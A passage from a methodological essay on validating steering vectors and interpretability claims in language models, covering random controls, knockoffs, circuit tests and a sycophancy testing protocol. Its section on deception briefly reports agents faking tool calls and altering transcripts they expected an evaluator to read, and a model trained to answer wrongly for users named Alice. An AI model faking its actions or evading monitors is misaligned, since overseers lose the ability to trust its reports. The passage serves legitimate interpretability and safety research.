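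Similarity between vectors is an unreliable guide to which rivals to test, so a researcher can't rule out a rival just because its vector is nearly perpendicular to v. Raj steered with each of the seven behaviour vectors and measured its effect on the other six behaviours, at seven depths in each of the four models. The cosine similarity between two vectors weakly predicted the direction of the side effect (a rank correlation of 0.29) and barely predicted its size (0.04).

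### Shuffled labels

A researcher can shuffle labels at two points in the loop. Shuffling which texts count as steered and which as clean at the end breaks the link between the labels and the difference that steering created. A classifier trained on the shuffled labels then scores 0.5 on fresh examples. The real result looks impressive by comparison, but it would look just as impressive if the steering vector had been random. This shuffle can therefore detect overfitting, but it can't show whether the result comes from the edit itself.

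Shuffling the labels in the original contrastive pairs is more useful. For each pair, the researcher tosses a coin to decide which reply to call sycophantic, then computes a vector from the relabelled pairs and uses it in place of v in the rest of the procedure. This vector comes from the same texts, layer and averaging as v, so it tests whether those alone would have produced the result.

The shuffled vector can turn out to be v itself. Suppose every pair differs by exactly v. If the coin flips reverse 46 of 100 pairs, the new average is (54 − 46)/100 × v = 0.08v, and rescaling it to the original length gives v again. If they reverse more than half the pairs, the result is −v.

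Real pairs also differ in other ways, which weakens the problem but doesn't remove it. Of the 320 shuffled vectors in *SteerCheck*, 25.3% had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real vector. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, and their similarities with it ranged from 0.80 to 0.93. Because of those four, the real vector failed the comparison, with an adjusted p-value of 0.016 against the strict limit of 0.01 that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. They kept the failing result but note that the comparison could hardly separate the vector from near-copies of itself.

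To show how serious this is for a given dataset, they recommend reporting

A = (root mean square of dᵢ·u) / (root mean square length of dᵢ)

where dᵢ is the difference between the activations of pair i, and u is the real vector rescaled to length one. A is roughly the standard deviation of the cosine similarity between shuffled vectors and the real one. The number of pairs cancels out of the calculation, so collecting more pairs doesn't help. Across 21 combinations of dataset, model and layer, all from two related Qwen models, the simulated standard deviation was between 0.44 and 0.92. For the random vectors it was 0.014.

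Near-copies of v and −v also cancel out when averaged. Raj's shuffled vectors could therefore have a mean effect near zero even if half of them worked as well as the real ones, so the spread of the individual results is more informative than the mean.

Even a vector that clearly outperforms random ones is probably not the only direction that works. When Luo and colleagues pooled all their control vectors, those with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the real vector (an angle of more than 70 degrees) had 73% of its effect.

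### The same network with random weights

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Because standard analyses did not correct for the number of voxels tested, they found some that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes the same kind of demonstration for neural networks, in which the researcher replaces a network's weights with random numbers and checks whether the analysis still finds something.

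In the paper's example, the researchers ran 300 sentences from film reviews through a randomised version of BERT, an early language model, and averaged the activations over each sentence. Some of the main directions of variation correlated with whether the review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe could predict this with some success. The researchers deliberately left out the correction for multiple tests, which would remove these weak correlations. Cases are harder when a probe clearly beats guessing but does no better than it would on a random network.

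To detect those cases, they propose randomising the weights many times, repeating the whole analysis on each random network, and calculating the p-value with the formula above. They tried this on three probing tasks, with 100 random networks each:

- Probes for sentiment beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer could the researchers distinguish them statistically from probes on random networks.
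- Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random networks only in the middle layers.
- Probes for the location of a named place explained about 45% of the variation using only the word embeddings of Pythia-160M. Here the researchers randomised the later weights but kept the embeddings. Passing the embeddings through random layers reduced the figure to about 38%, and the trained model was significantly better by its final layers.

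Random networks do well because even random weights give "wonderful" and "dreadful" different vectors, and a probe can learn which is positive and which is negative. Comparing the trained model with a random one measures what training added to the information already in the words. It doesn't show that BERT has no representation of sentiment, and in fact the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers.

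This control would also show that the test on stored activations is circular, since a vector added to a random network is just as easy to recover as one added to the trained model. With steered text, the researcher could run the replies through random networks and train a new probe on each, because v has no particular meaning in a network with different weights. If these probes separate steered replies from clean ones as well as a probe on the trained model does, the separation doesn't require anything the model learned.

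The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretability result can fail:

- Estimation error: the result depends on the sample, the random seed or a missing correction for multiple tests.
- Misspecification: even the best explanation of the kind the researcher allows fits the network poorly.
- Non-identifiability: several incompatible explanations fit equally well.
- Mismatch: the researcher measures one thing and makes a claim about another.

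If a researcher steers a model with a vector v and then finds v in its activations, the measurement is accurate, but it is evidence about the edit rather than the clean model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests that comparison with random networks and similar nulls addresses much of this kind of failure. With steering, the comparison would help only if the researcher applied the same edit to the random networks.

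The paper calls removing dead-salmon results "a low bar" because it leaves the problem of non-identifiability. Suppose a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. A circuit containing only A reproduces every output, and so does a circuit containing only B. Both are as small as possible, so simplicity is no reason to prefer one over the other. An intervention can show that both are incomplete. If the input is 0 and the researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only B predicts 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when the researcher sets B to 1. Both circuits might still easily beat anything found in a random network.

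### Corrections for searching and repeated checking

Researchers also use statistical tools to correct for how many features they searched and how often they looked at the results. These tools address selection and sampling error, but they can't remove a signal that the edit created, because that signal is not due to chance.

One such tool gives every feature a fake competitor, called a knockoff. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used knockoffs to look for features related to the sentiment of film reviews in Pythia-70M, starting from the 512 most active of 32,768 features:

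1. Generate a knockoff of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features, without using the sentiment labels.
2. Train one classifier on all the features and knockoffs together.
3. For each feature, calculate W, the size of its weight minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
4. Select the features with W of at least t, where t is the smallest threshold for which (1 + number of features with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) is at most 0.1.

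An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it, so the number of large negative scores estimates how many irrelevant features have large positive ones. Enkhbayar's threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed, so at most 11 others can have scored −0.158 or below. Over many uses, the method should keep the average share of false discoveries at or below 10%.

That guarantee requires the knockoffs to follow the same distribution as the features. Enkhbayar generated them from a normal distribution, although one of the strongest features was active on only about 5% of sentences, so its distribution is far from normal. Enkhbayar describes the 383 rejected features as noise or spurious correlations, but a feature can miss the threshold because its signal is weak. The selected features are associated with sentiment, but Enkhbayar acknowledges that they may not cause anything.

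With "steered" and "clean" as the labels, the knockoff method would tend to select the features that overlap with v, whatever v represents.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed three strict tests for circuits in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*. The tests check whether the circuit performs as well as the whole model, whether removing it removes everything relevant to the task, and whether every connection in it is needed. Two circuits built into models by hand passed all three. Of four circuits discovered in trained models, one passed two tests and another passed one. The other two, the GPT-2 circuits for the Mary-and-John task and for comparing years, passed none. Removing about half the connections in the circuit for years did not make it less faithful to the model.

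Two less strict tests compare a circuit with random ones. In the first, the circuits that failed every strict test still reproduced the model's behaviour significantly better than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. The second test compares the damage done by removing each circuit, and its result can depend on where the random circuits come from. When Shi and colleagues drew them from the connections outside the circuit under test, removing the real circuit did significantly more damage in all four cases. But removing a circuit for completing Python documentation no longer did significantly more damage when they drew the random circuits from the whole model.

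A comparison with random circuits is misleading if the researcher created the behaviour by editing one attention head. A small circuit containing that head could explain the difference between edited and unedited runs better than nearly all random circuits of the same size, because most of them don't contain the head.

A different error arises when a researcher checks the results after every batch and stops when they look good, because the good results may be a lucky streak. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) replaces the usual confidence interval with a confidence sequence. This is a series of intervals, one after each run, with at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the researcher can stop at any time.

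The method also lets researchers focus on the interventions that seem most likely to fail. To keep this from distorting the average, they multiply each result by the intervention's probability under the original plan divided by its probability under the new one. They still draw a fixed share of interventions from the original plan, so that no result gets too much weight.

Asiaee tested sets of attention heads on the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2. It took 102 runs to establish with 95% confidence that patching a set of 13 heads restored at least 90% of the behaviour on average, compared with 1,875 runs using a simpler kind of confidence sequence. In another experiment, a simplified version of an image classifier agreed with the original on 99% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but on only 69% when the chance was 50%. A certified score therefore applies only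 to the interventions the researcher chose to sample. Asiaee says the method deals with estimation and does not show whether an explanation captures the right causal structure.

Undoing an ablation is an extreme example, because recovery is always 1 whatever the component does. By Asiaee's simplest formula, 738 runs planned in advance would therefore establish with 95% confidence that average recovery is at least 0.95.

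Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that scores from ordinary activations, however accurately measured, need not determine even the sign of an edit's effect. Suppose an activation has two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and h₂ is zero on every text the researcher observes. One network outputs h₁ and another outputs h₁ + 100h₂. They give the same output on every observed text, so correlations, probes and knockoffs can't distinguish them. But adding 1 to h₂ doesn't change the first network's output, while it raises the second's by 100.

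Experiments by Guo and colleagues suggest that this matters in practice. They switched off single features in four language models and predicted whether the probability of the answer would rise or fall. Predictions from gradients had the right sign in 91% to 97% of the cases where there was any effect, compared with 17% to 35% for predictions from probes. The probes did worse than chance partly because they read only the last token. They therefore predicted no change for features that were active only on earlier tokens, which the researchers counted as wrong.

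They point out that controlling selection error, as Enkhbayar does, doesn't test the effect of an intervention. Studies of steered models test that effect but don't show what the model does without steering. In the network that outputs h₁ + 100h₂, steering along h₂ has a large and repeatable effect, although h₂ is zero on every text the researcher observed. More steered runs would measure that effect more precisely, but they wouldn't show whether the clean model ever moves along h₂ by itself.

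## Tests on inputs and values the edit did not produce

A researcher has to read the clean model's activations on ordinary inputs to find out whether they vary along a direction without the edit. If they do, the researcher can set the activation along that direction to a value it took on one of those inputs and see whether the behaviour changes. A direction can steer a model strongly and still fail these tests, because the edit produced neither the inputs nor the values.

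Che and Li ran tests of this kind on two features that another team had found in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder. One feature is more active when the model knows about the film, song, city or basketball player named in the prompt, and the other is more active when it doesn't. An entity counted as known if the model had answered at least two questions about it correctly, and as unknown if it had got every question wrong. The features seemed to explain abstention, where the model gives no real answer, for example by saying it doesn't know.

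The usual tests gave positive results. On 800 held-out entities, the known-entity and unknown-entity features separated known from unknown entities with AUROCs of 0.874 and 0.745, respectively. Steering along the unknown-entity feature raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities.

### Setting a feature to a natural value

That steering vector was about twice as long as the activation it changed. It pushed the feature to about 118, but without an edit the feature never went above 32 on test questions. Che and Li therefore tried two settings on 400 new questions, editing only at the last token of the entity's name. Setting the feature to 15.5, roughly its 95th percentile on ordinary questions, changed abstention from 37.0% to 38.5%, a difference of 1.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 4.2). Setting it to 118 raised abstention by 12 percentage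 points.

The 1.5 points should be compared with 12, not 46, because the original steering also edited the tokens after the name. Setting the feature to 15.5 was a large edit. The feature's median was 4.8, so the edit typically raised it by more than 10, whereas its average gap between matched unknown and known entities in a later experiment was only 4.6.

A null result could also mean that edits of natural size never have a detectable effect. To check this, Che and Li used a direction for refusing to answer. Setting the value along this direction to its average on prompts that told the model to refuse raised refusals by 29 points, so the method can detect an effect.

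One test of the known-entity feature changed only the name in a question, for example from a video game's common name to a rare abbreviation. Across 500 such pairs, the common name raised both accuracy, by 11.2 points, and the feature's value. Copying the entire activation from the common-name prompt into the rare-name prompt raised accuracy by 10.6 points, while copying only the feature's value changed accuracy by −0.2 points. The helpful information was therefore present at the layer and token where the activation was copied, but the feature didn't carry it.

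### Installation, removal and rescue

Che and Li's main tests use pairs of inputs. The target input, c₁, usually produces the behaviour, and the comparison input, c₀, usually doesn't. Here c₁ asks about an unknown entity and c₀ asks the same sort of question about a known one. Let Z₁ and Z₀ be the feature's natural values on the two inputs, and let Y(c, z) be the behaviour on input c when the researcher sets the feature to z. The natural contrast is

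Δ = average of Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the target's value into the comparison input, and removal does the reverse:

installation = average of [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = average of [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

Che and Li also use downstream rescue, described earlier. If the average behaviour on the target input is Y₁ without an edit, Y_U after an edit at an earlier layer, and Y_R when the researcher also restores the feature to its natural value further along, then

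rescue = (Y_R − Y_U) / (Y₁ − Y_U)

Che and Li fitted a direction in Llama 3.1 8B as the difference in means between unknown and known entities, and tested it on 400 pairs. The unedited model abstained on 299 of the unknown-entity questions and 120 of the known-entity ones, a difference of 179. Installing the natural values on the known-entity questions raised abstentions from 120 to 280, or 0.89 of that difference (160/179). Removing them from the unknown-entity questions lowered abstentions only from 299 to 287, or 0.07 of the difference (12/179). An edit at layer 12 lowered abstentions from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction at layer 15 raised them to 262, recovering 0.26 of the drop (13/50).

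| What they edited | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Direction for unknown entities | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| Direction for unknown entities | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Published unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | not run |
| Published known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | not run |

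The agreement features are an example of a good result. They help Pythia predict "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Installing or removing their natural values accounted for nearly all of the 7.32-logit contrast, while random sets of equally active features changed it by 0.28 to 0.65 logits.

Removal and rescue can disagree even when the model uses the feature. Suppose components A and B both carry a signal, and an edit silences both. If either signal is enough for the behaviour, removing A from the unedited model changes nothing because B still works, but restoring A in the edited model brings the behaviour back. If the behaviour needs both signals, removing A from the unedited model stops it, but restoring A alone in the edited model doesn't help. Che and Li therefore take the larger of the removal and rescue fractions as their measure of how much the model uses a feature.

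Gemma's direction fits the case where the behaviour needs several signals, because removal affects the behaviour, while installation and rescue have little effect. Llama's direction is harder to explain. A backup signal elsewhere would account for the high installation and low removal, but rescue should then have been high too, and it was only 0.26. Later components may also compensate for an edit, as other studies have found, which would make the effects of both removal and rescue look too small.

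### How much the audit can settle

The figures for the two published features are imprecise. With 148 pairs, the interval around 0.12 runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the unknown-entity feature might account for none of the contrast or as much as a third of it. The audit gives good reason to doubt that this feature is the main mechanism, but it doesn't show that the feature has no effect.

A weak removal result may also reflect where the researcher edited. Removing the refusal direction at one layer and token lowered refusals by 6 points, while ablating it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. Results also depend on the method used to set the value. For the agreement features, a second method matched the requested values far more closely, yet installation fell to 0.80 and rescue to 0.56. A natural value of one feature can still combine unnaturally with the rest of the activation, so the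 concern about dormant pathways is smaller here but remains.

Setting a direction to a natural value can fail for reasons unrelated to the direction. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) studied vectors that make a model perform a task, such as translating English into Spanish, when the examples in its prompt are scrambled. The vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural difference between a scrambled and a correct prompt in a Qwen model, and 26 times as long in a Llama model. At those lengths, they had 54% and 82%, respectively, of the effect of copying in the correct prompt's activations at the chosen layer and every later one. When scaled down to the natural length, they had less than 2% of that effect.

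This resembles the entity result, but copying the correct prompt's complete activation at that one layer also had an effect of less than 2%, so even a perfect direction would have failed there. Che and Li's test with the names of video games is more informative because copying the complete activation worked, which shows that the failure was due to the feature. A test at natural values should always include copying the complete activation as a comparison.

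Shih and colleagues also report a positive result that is unlikely to arise by accident. They fine-tuned models to apply a list of moves and write down the state after each one. The state includes a bit that depends on the order of the moves. They changed the model's internal value for that bit, left the written text alone, and checked the next state the model wrote. The correct next state depends on the next move, which the edit doesn't contain, so a vector that merely pushed the model towards one answer couldn't reliably produce it. In two versions of the task, the model continued from the edited bit in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind.

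Sycophancy has no exact rule like that, but a researcher can use the same idea because the deferential answer depends on what the user believes. When a user asks whether a statement is true, the deferential answer is "yes" if the user believes a false statement and "no" if the user disbelieves a true one. A vector that only makes the model say "yes" would not produce the deferential answer in the second case.

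### Natural and human-written examples

For many behaviours, the simplest way to avoid circular evidence is to test on examples produced without the edit, either replies from the unedited model or text that people wrote. The two can give different results, since the model may represent a behaviour such as flattery differently when reading it than when writing it.

Sycophancy is common enough for this test. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, gave Qwen3-30B questions that people often get wrong, along with the user's own guess. Before any steering, 49.8% of the replies agreed with the user's misinformation. A researcher can sort such replies by content and check whether the activations behind the sycophantic ones project further along v. There is no particular reason an arbitrary v would pass, but it could score slightly above or below 0.5 by chance,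 so the random vectors from the previous section are still necessary.

The test examples have to differ from the training examples in content, not only in wording. Che and Li found that 113 of the 120 rows in the published test set for the agreement features repeated material from the training set, so they wrote new sentences with nouns that the features' discoverers had not used. For sycophancy, five wordings of the same question are closer to one example than to five, so they should all go in the training set or all go in the test set.

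### Examples that separate the target from its rivals

Natural examples can share the confound that misled the researcher in the first place, such as the warmth of most flattering replies.

Klein (2026) proves in *Decodability Is Not Validity* that accuracy can't reveal whether a score also measures a rival concept. Let T be 1 if the target concept is present and 0 if not, and let N be the same for the rival. The scores s₁ = T and s₂ = T + 0.5N both have an AUROC of exactly 1, although s₂ also measures the rival, because s₂ is 1 or 1.5 when the target is present and 0 or 0.5 when it is absent.

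A dissociation set separates the target from the rival by including examples of each without the other. The "dreadful but not evil" prompts supplied one half of such a set for the evil vector. The set must also include ordinary examples, because a score that measured only the absence of the rival would rank the two dissociated groups perfectly.

Klein applied this to restaurant reviews, where the target was the reviewer's opinion of the service and the rival was their opinion of the food. The two agreed in 90% of the training reviews. People had edited reviews to change only the opinion of the food. Among probes of Qwen2.5-7B that were statistically tied with the most accurate one, these edits moved the service score by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Swapping neutral words for synonyms hardly moved the score. When opinions of food and service were no longer correlated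 in the training reviews, the food edits had a much smaller average effect, though they still shifted the scores of individual reviews.

In Klein's study, the two AI judges that checked the edits accepted only 41% of those for the restaurant reviews, so the accepted edits may not be typical. A dissociation set, like a rival vector, also covers only the rivals that somebody thought of.

A vector meant to capture sycophancy may instead capture agreement in general. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) built a vector from the difference between disagreeing and agreeing activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and used it to make the model less agreeable. Each topic appeared twice, with the user taking opposite sides. The unsteered model told users both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats, which is good evidence of sycophancy. It also agreed that the Earth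 is round and disagreed that it is flat.

Steering cut agreement by 89% on the topics where the model had agreed with both sides. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round or that the Moon landing happened, by 14% from a similar starting level. A test using only false claims would have missed this second drop, because the model already rejected them. The vector is therefore not specific to sycophancy, though it affects sycophantic agreement much more. Buchan suggests that this may have to do with how shallow the agreement was. A model's answers about cats are presumably easier to change than its answers about the shape of the Earth.

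Vennemeyer and colleagues seem to contradict this. They built separate vectors for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise, and report that each behaviour can be steered with little effect on the others. Steering along the sycophantic-agreement vector changed sycophantic agreement by 16.6 points and the most affected other behaviour by 1.0 point, averaged over the layers of Qwen3-30B.

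The paper's main experiment can't fully support that conclusion. The unsteered model agreed with every correct claim and almost no false ones, so a plain agreement vector could only have raised sycophantic agreement when added and lowered genuine agreement when subtracted. The paper reports those same two patterns. The test on common misconceptions is better evidence because the unsteered model already showed plenty of sycophantic agreement. In that test, each vector still moved its own behaviour more than any other, by a factor of 4.5 for sycophantic agreement and 2.9 for genuine agreement.

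The two studies are probably compatible. Buchan contrasted all agreement with all disagreement and edited layer 8. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement are almost identical in the first ten layers (cosine similarity about 0.99) and nearly perpendicular by layer 25, so an early vector made from mixed examples should affect both kinds of agreement.

Sycophantic agreement has a further rival, because it combines agreement with falsehood. A direction that adds a signal for agreeing to a signal for saying something false would rank sycophantic replies highest, even if the model had no signal for sycophancy. Four kinds of reply can expose this:

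| Reply | Agreement plus falsehood | Sycophancy alone |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with a false claim | 2 | 1 |
| Agrees with a true claim | 1 | 0 |
| Wrongly rejects a true claim | 1 | 0 |
| Rightly rejects a false claim | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the second and third scores from the first, then adding the fourth, gives 0 for the sum of two signals and 1 for sycophancy alone.

### Predictions fixed in advance

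Researchers who write down their predictions before measuring anything can't adjust the layer, the threshold or the hypothesis afterwards. This isn't enough to make a test sound, because v will turn up in new activations from a model steered with v even if the hypothesis is wrong. The test also has to use new cases where a wrong hypothesis would make wrong predictions.

*ObserverBench* (Erramilli, 2026) provides a framework for tests of this sort. One experiment again used prompts about who gave what to whom. The task was to choose a group of attention heads in GPT-2 whose removal would reduce the model's preference for the right name by 1 logit. Two methods learned from the measured effects of 160 groups. In each of 48 rounds, they had to pick from 30 unmeasured groups or choose to do nothing. Erramilli fixed all the choices before measuring the chosen groups on 512 new prompts.

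One method predicted the average reduction in the preference and picked the group whose prediction was closest to the target of 1 logit. The other predicted how far the reduction on each prompt would typically be from 1. These can differ. If removing a group reduces the preference by 0 on half the prompts and by 2 on the rest, the average is exactly 1, but every prompt misses the target by 1. The first method missed by 1.093 logits on average, worse than the 1.000 from doing nothing. The second missed by 0.891.

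Erramilli also requires the unedited model to be able to do the task before anyone looks at an intervention's effects. Qwen2.5-7B scored 92.97% on a copying task where the rule required 95%, so that study stopped. The replacement study kept only prompts the model could already handle, under a rule fixed before the new analysis. An earlier GPT-2 experiment had left out the option of doing nothing, which beat both methods. Erramilli reported this and added the option. However, Erramilli chose the target of 1 logit after looking at pilot results, and at a target of 0.5 the better method did 46% worse than doing nothing. Erramilli says the procedure is "not an independent preregistration".

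Success on such a task shows that a researcher understands how the model responds to losing attention heads. A claim about the unedited model also needs predictions about unedited runs. In a modest example from Buchan, activations recorded just before the reply predicted whether the unsteered model would agree on held-out topics, with an AUROC of 0.81 at layer 8. Buchan also predicted how strongly steering would affect 12 new topics, using only how often the unsteered model agreed with both sides. The predictions correlated with the results at 0.84, with one bad miss on whether zoos are ethical, where the prediction was 72% and the result was 24%.

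Explanations with several steps offer more to check. *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets out conditions for checking them. At each step, the value in the explanation should match the value decoded from the network, and replacing that part of the network with the explanation's version should leave the output unchanged. Researchers should test the steps both singly and chained together, because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is right on 95% of inputs, the full chain could still fail on as many as half of the inputs. Palumbo and colleagues estimate the failure rate from the share of test inputs that violate a condition. If 300 inputs produce no failures, the rate is below 1% with 95% confidence.

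### When natural examples are too rare

The best argument for using steered data is that researchers have no other way to study some behaviours. Smith and colleagues argue that sycophancy is easy to measure from a model's replies but strategic deception is not. To label a reply as strategic, researchers must know how the model would have acted in other circumstances. For example, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. The answers are misleading, but the model may only be reacting to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything.

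The shortage may be easing. Erramilli describes a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents faked some of their tool calls and tried to alter the transcripts they expected an evaluator to read. They made little effort to change reasoning they didn't expect anyone to log, which is the kind of difference Smith and colleagues want to see. But a few incidents involving one company's models don't provide a test set for other companies' models.

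A researcher who has no natural examples of deception can still test a deception vector on behaviors that might be mistaken for it, such as honest mistakes, fiction and role-play, which are common in model outputs. If the vector responds to honest mistakes as strongly as it does to steered deception, it is mislabeled. Passing this test, however, doesn't show that the vector would detect natural deception.

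Even a few natural examples can be useful evidence. Suppose a researcher finds five independent, naturally occurring deceptive replies, and each projects further along v than 95% of matched honest replies. If v had nothing to do with deception, the chance of all five doing so would be 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. But this result only shows, with 95% confidence, that v would catch at least 55% of such cases. That may be enough to justify more research on v, but not to rely on it as a monitor.

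Otherwise, the researcher can make a weaker claim and say which one it is:

- Adding v makes this model produce text that readers judge deceptive. Steered text can support this directly.
- The clean model moves along v when it says something it would otherwise call false. This concerns lying rather than strategic deception, and ordinary examples are easier to find. Smith and colleagues warn, however, that a prompt can change what a model believes, so a contradiction between two conversations isn't always a lie.
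- The clean model moves along v in simple cases of misleading somebody, such as bluffing in a game. Whether this carries over to more complex cases remains a guess until someone has a complex case.
- Models trained to deceive in a particular way move along v when they do so. The result applies to planted deception, which may be a reflex.

None of these amounts to "v is the model's deception direction".

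### A protocol for the sycophancy direction

The full claim can be tested for sycophancy. Suppose a researcher has a vector v for layer 13 of an open model and wants to test this claim: "When a user asserts something that the clean model knows to be false, the activation at the last token before the reply moves along v, and this movement helps to make the model agree." The claim covers one model, one layer, one token and one kind of sycophancy, so flattery would need a separate test.

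The researcher needs three sources of data, none of which contains steered text:

- 600 factual questions that the model answers correctly when nobody suggests an answer. Each comes in two versions, one where the user believes a particular wrong answer and one where the user mentions that a stranger believes it. The wrong answer appears in both, so the model can't differ between them just because it has seen it.
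- Short human-written replies of the four kinds in the table above, each in a warm and a plain version.
- Questions that real people asked while holding a mistaken belief.

The researcher splits the questions by topic, using 200 to compute v from clean runs and choose the settings, and the other 400 for testing. The size of the test set matters because Che and Li's 400 pairs in Llama gave an interval of 0.84 to 0.95 for installation, while their 148 pairs in Gemma gave much wider intervals. All 400 questions stay in the test, including those on which the model keeps its answer, because selecting questions by a single sampled reply would bring back regression to the mean.

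The researcher writes down what would count as a pass before opening the test questions, then runs the tests in this order. The figures are invented for illustration.

1. Check that there is something to explain. Suppose the model repeats the wrong answer 50% of the time when the user believes it and 10% of the time when a stranger does. The natural contrast is 40 points. If it were indistinguishable from zero, the study would stop here.
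2. Measure the projection onto v just before each reply, using only the versions where the user holds the belief. It should be higher when the model is about to give in. Comparing the user's belief with the stranger's wouldn't be enough, because v might only detect the words "I think". Random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels go through the same test.
3. Run the dissociation tests. Sycophantic replies should stand out after allowing for agreement and falsehood, and warm honest replies should not project far along v. Half the questions should be worded so that deferring to the user means answering "no".
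4. Install and remove natural values. If installation raises the rate of wrong answers from 10% to 34%, it carries 24/40, or 0.6. If removal lowers it from 50% to 42%, it carries 8/40, or 0.2. Copying the complete activation shows how much any direction could achieve at this layer, and a warmth vector set to its own natural values shows how much a rival achieves.
5. Try a rescue. If an edit at layer 8 lowers the rate from 50% to 20% and restoring the projection onto v at layer 13 raises it to 35%, the rescue is 15/30, or 0.5.
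6. Repeat the projection test and removal on the questions from real people, with the predictions and all the settings already fixed.

Steering can come at any point, because a successful result supports only the claim that v can change the behaviour.

| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| v passes every test and clearly beats the warmth vector | The claim holds for this model, layer and kind of sycophancy |
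| v predicts giving in, but warm or genuinely agreeing replies project just as far | v tracks something broader than sycophancy and needs another name |
| v passes the dissociation tests, but installation, removal and rescue do little, although copying the complete activation works | v tracks sycophancy at this layer, but most of the effect travels along other directions |
| Copying the complete activation does little either | The researcher is probably editing the wrong layer or token, and the test says nothing about v |
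| Installation is strong, but removal is weak | Natural movement along v is enough to produce agreement, but the model has other routes or compensates |
| Removal is strong, but installation is weak | The model needs v, along with something else that the researcher hasn't found |
| Steering works, but v doesn't predict when the clean model gives in | v can make the model sycophantic, but there is no evidence that the clean model uses it |
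| v passes on the 400 questions and fails on those from real people | The result depends on how the researcher wrote the questions |

Real results will often fall between these rows. In the example, v scores 0.6 on installation, 0.2 on removal and 0.5 on rescue, which would suggest that v is one of several routes to agreement. If the warmth vector also scored 0.5 on installation, most of the support for this interpretation would disappear, because the researcher could no longer tell which of the two concepts produced the agreement.
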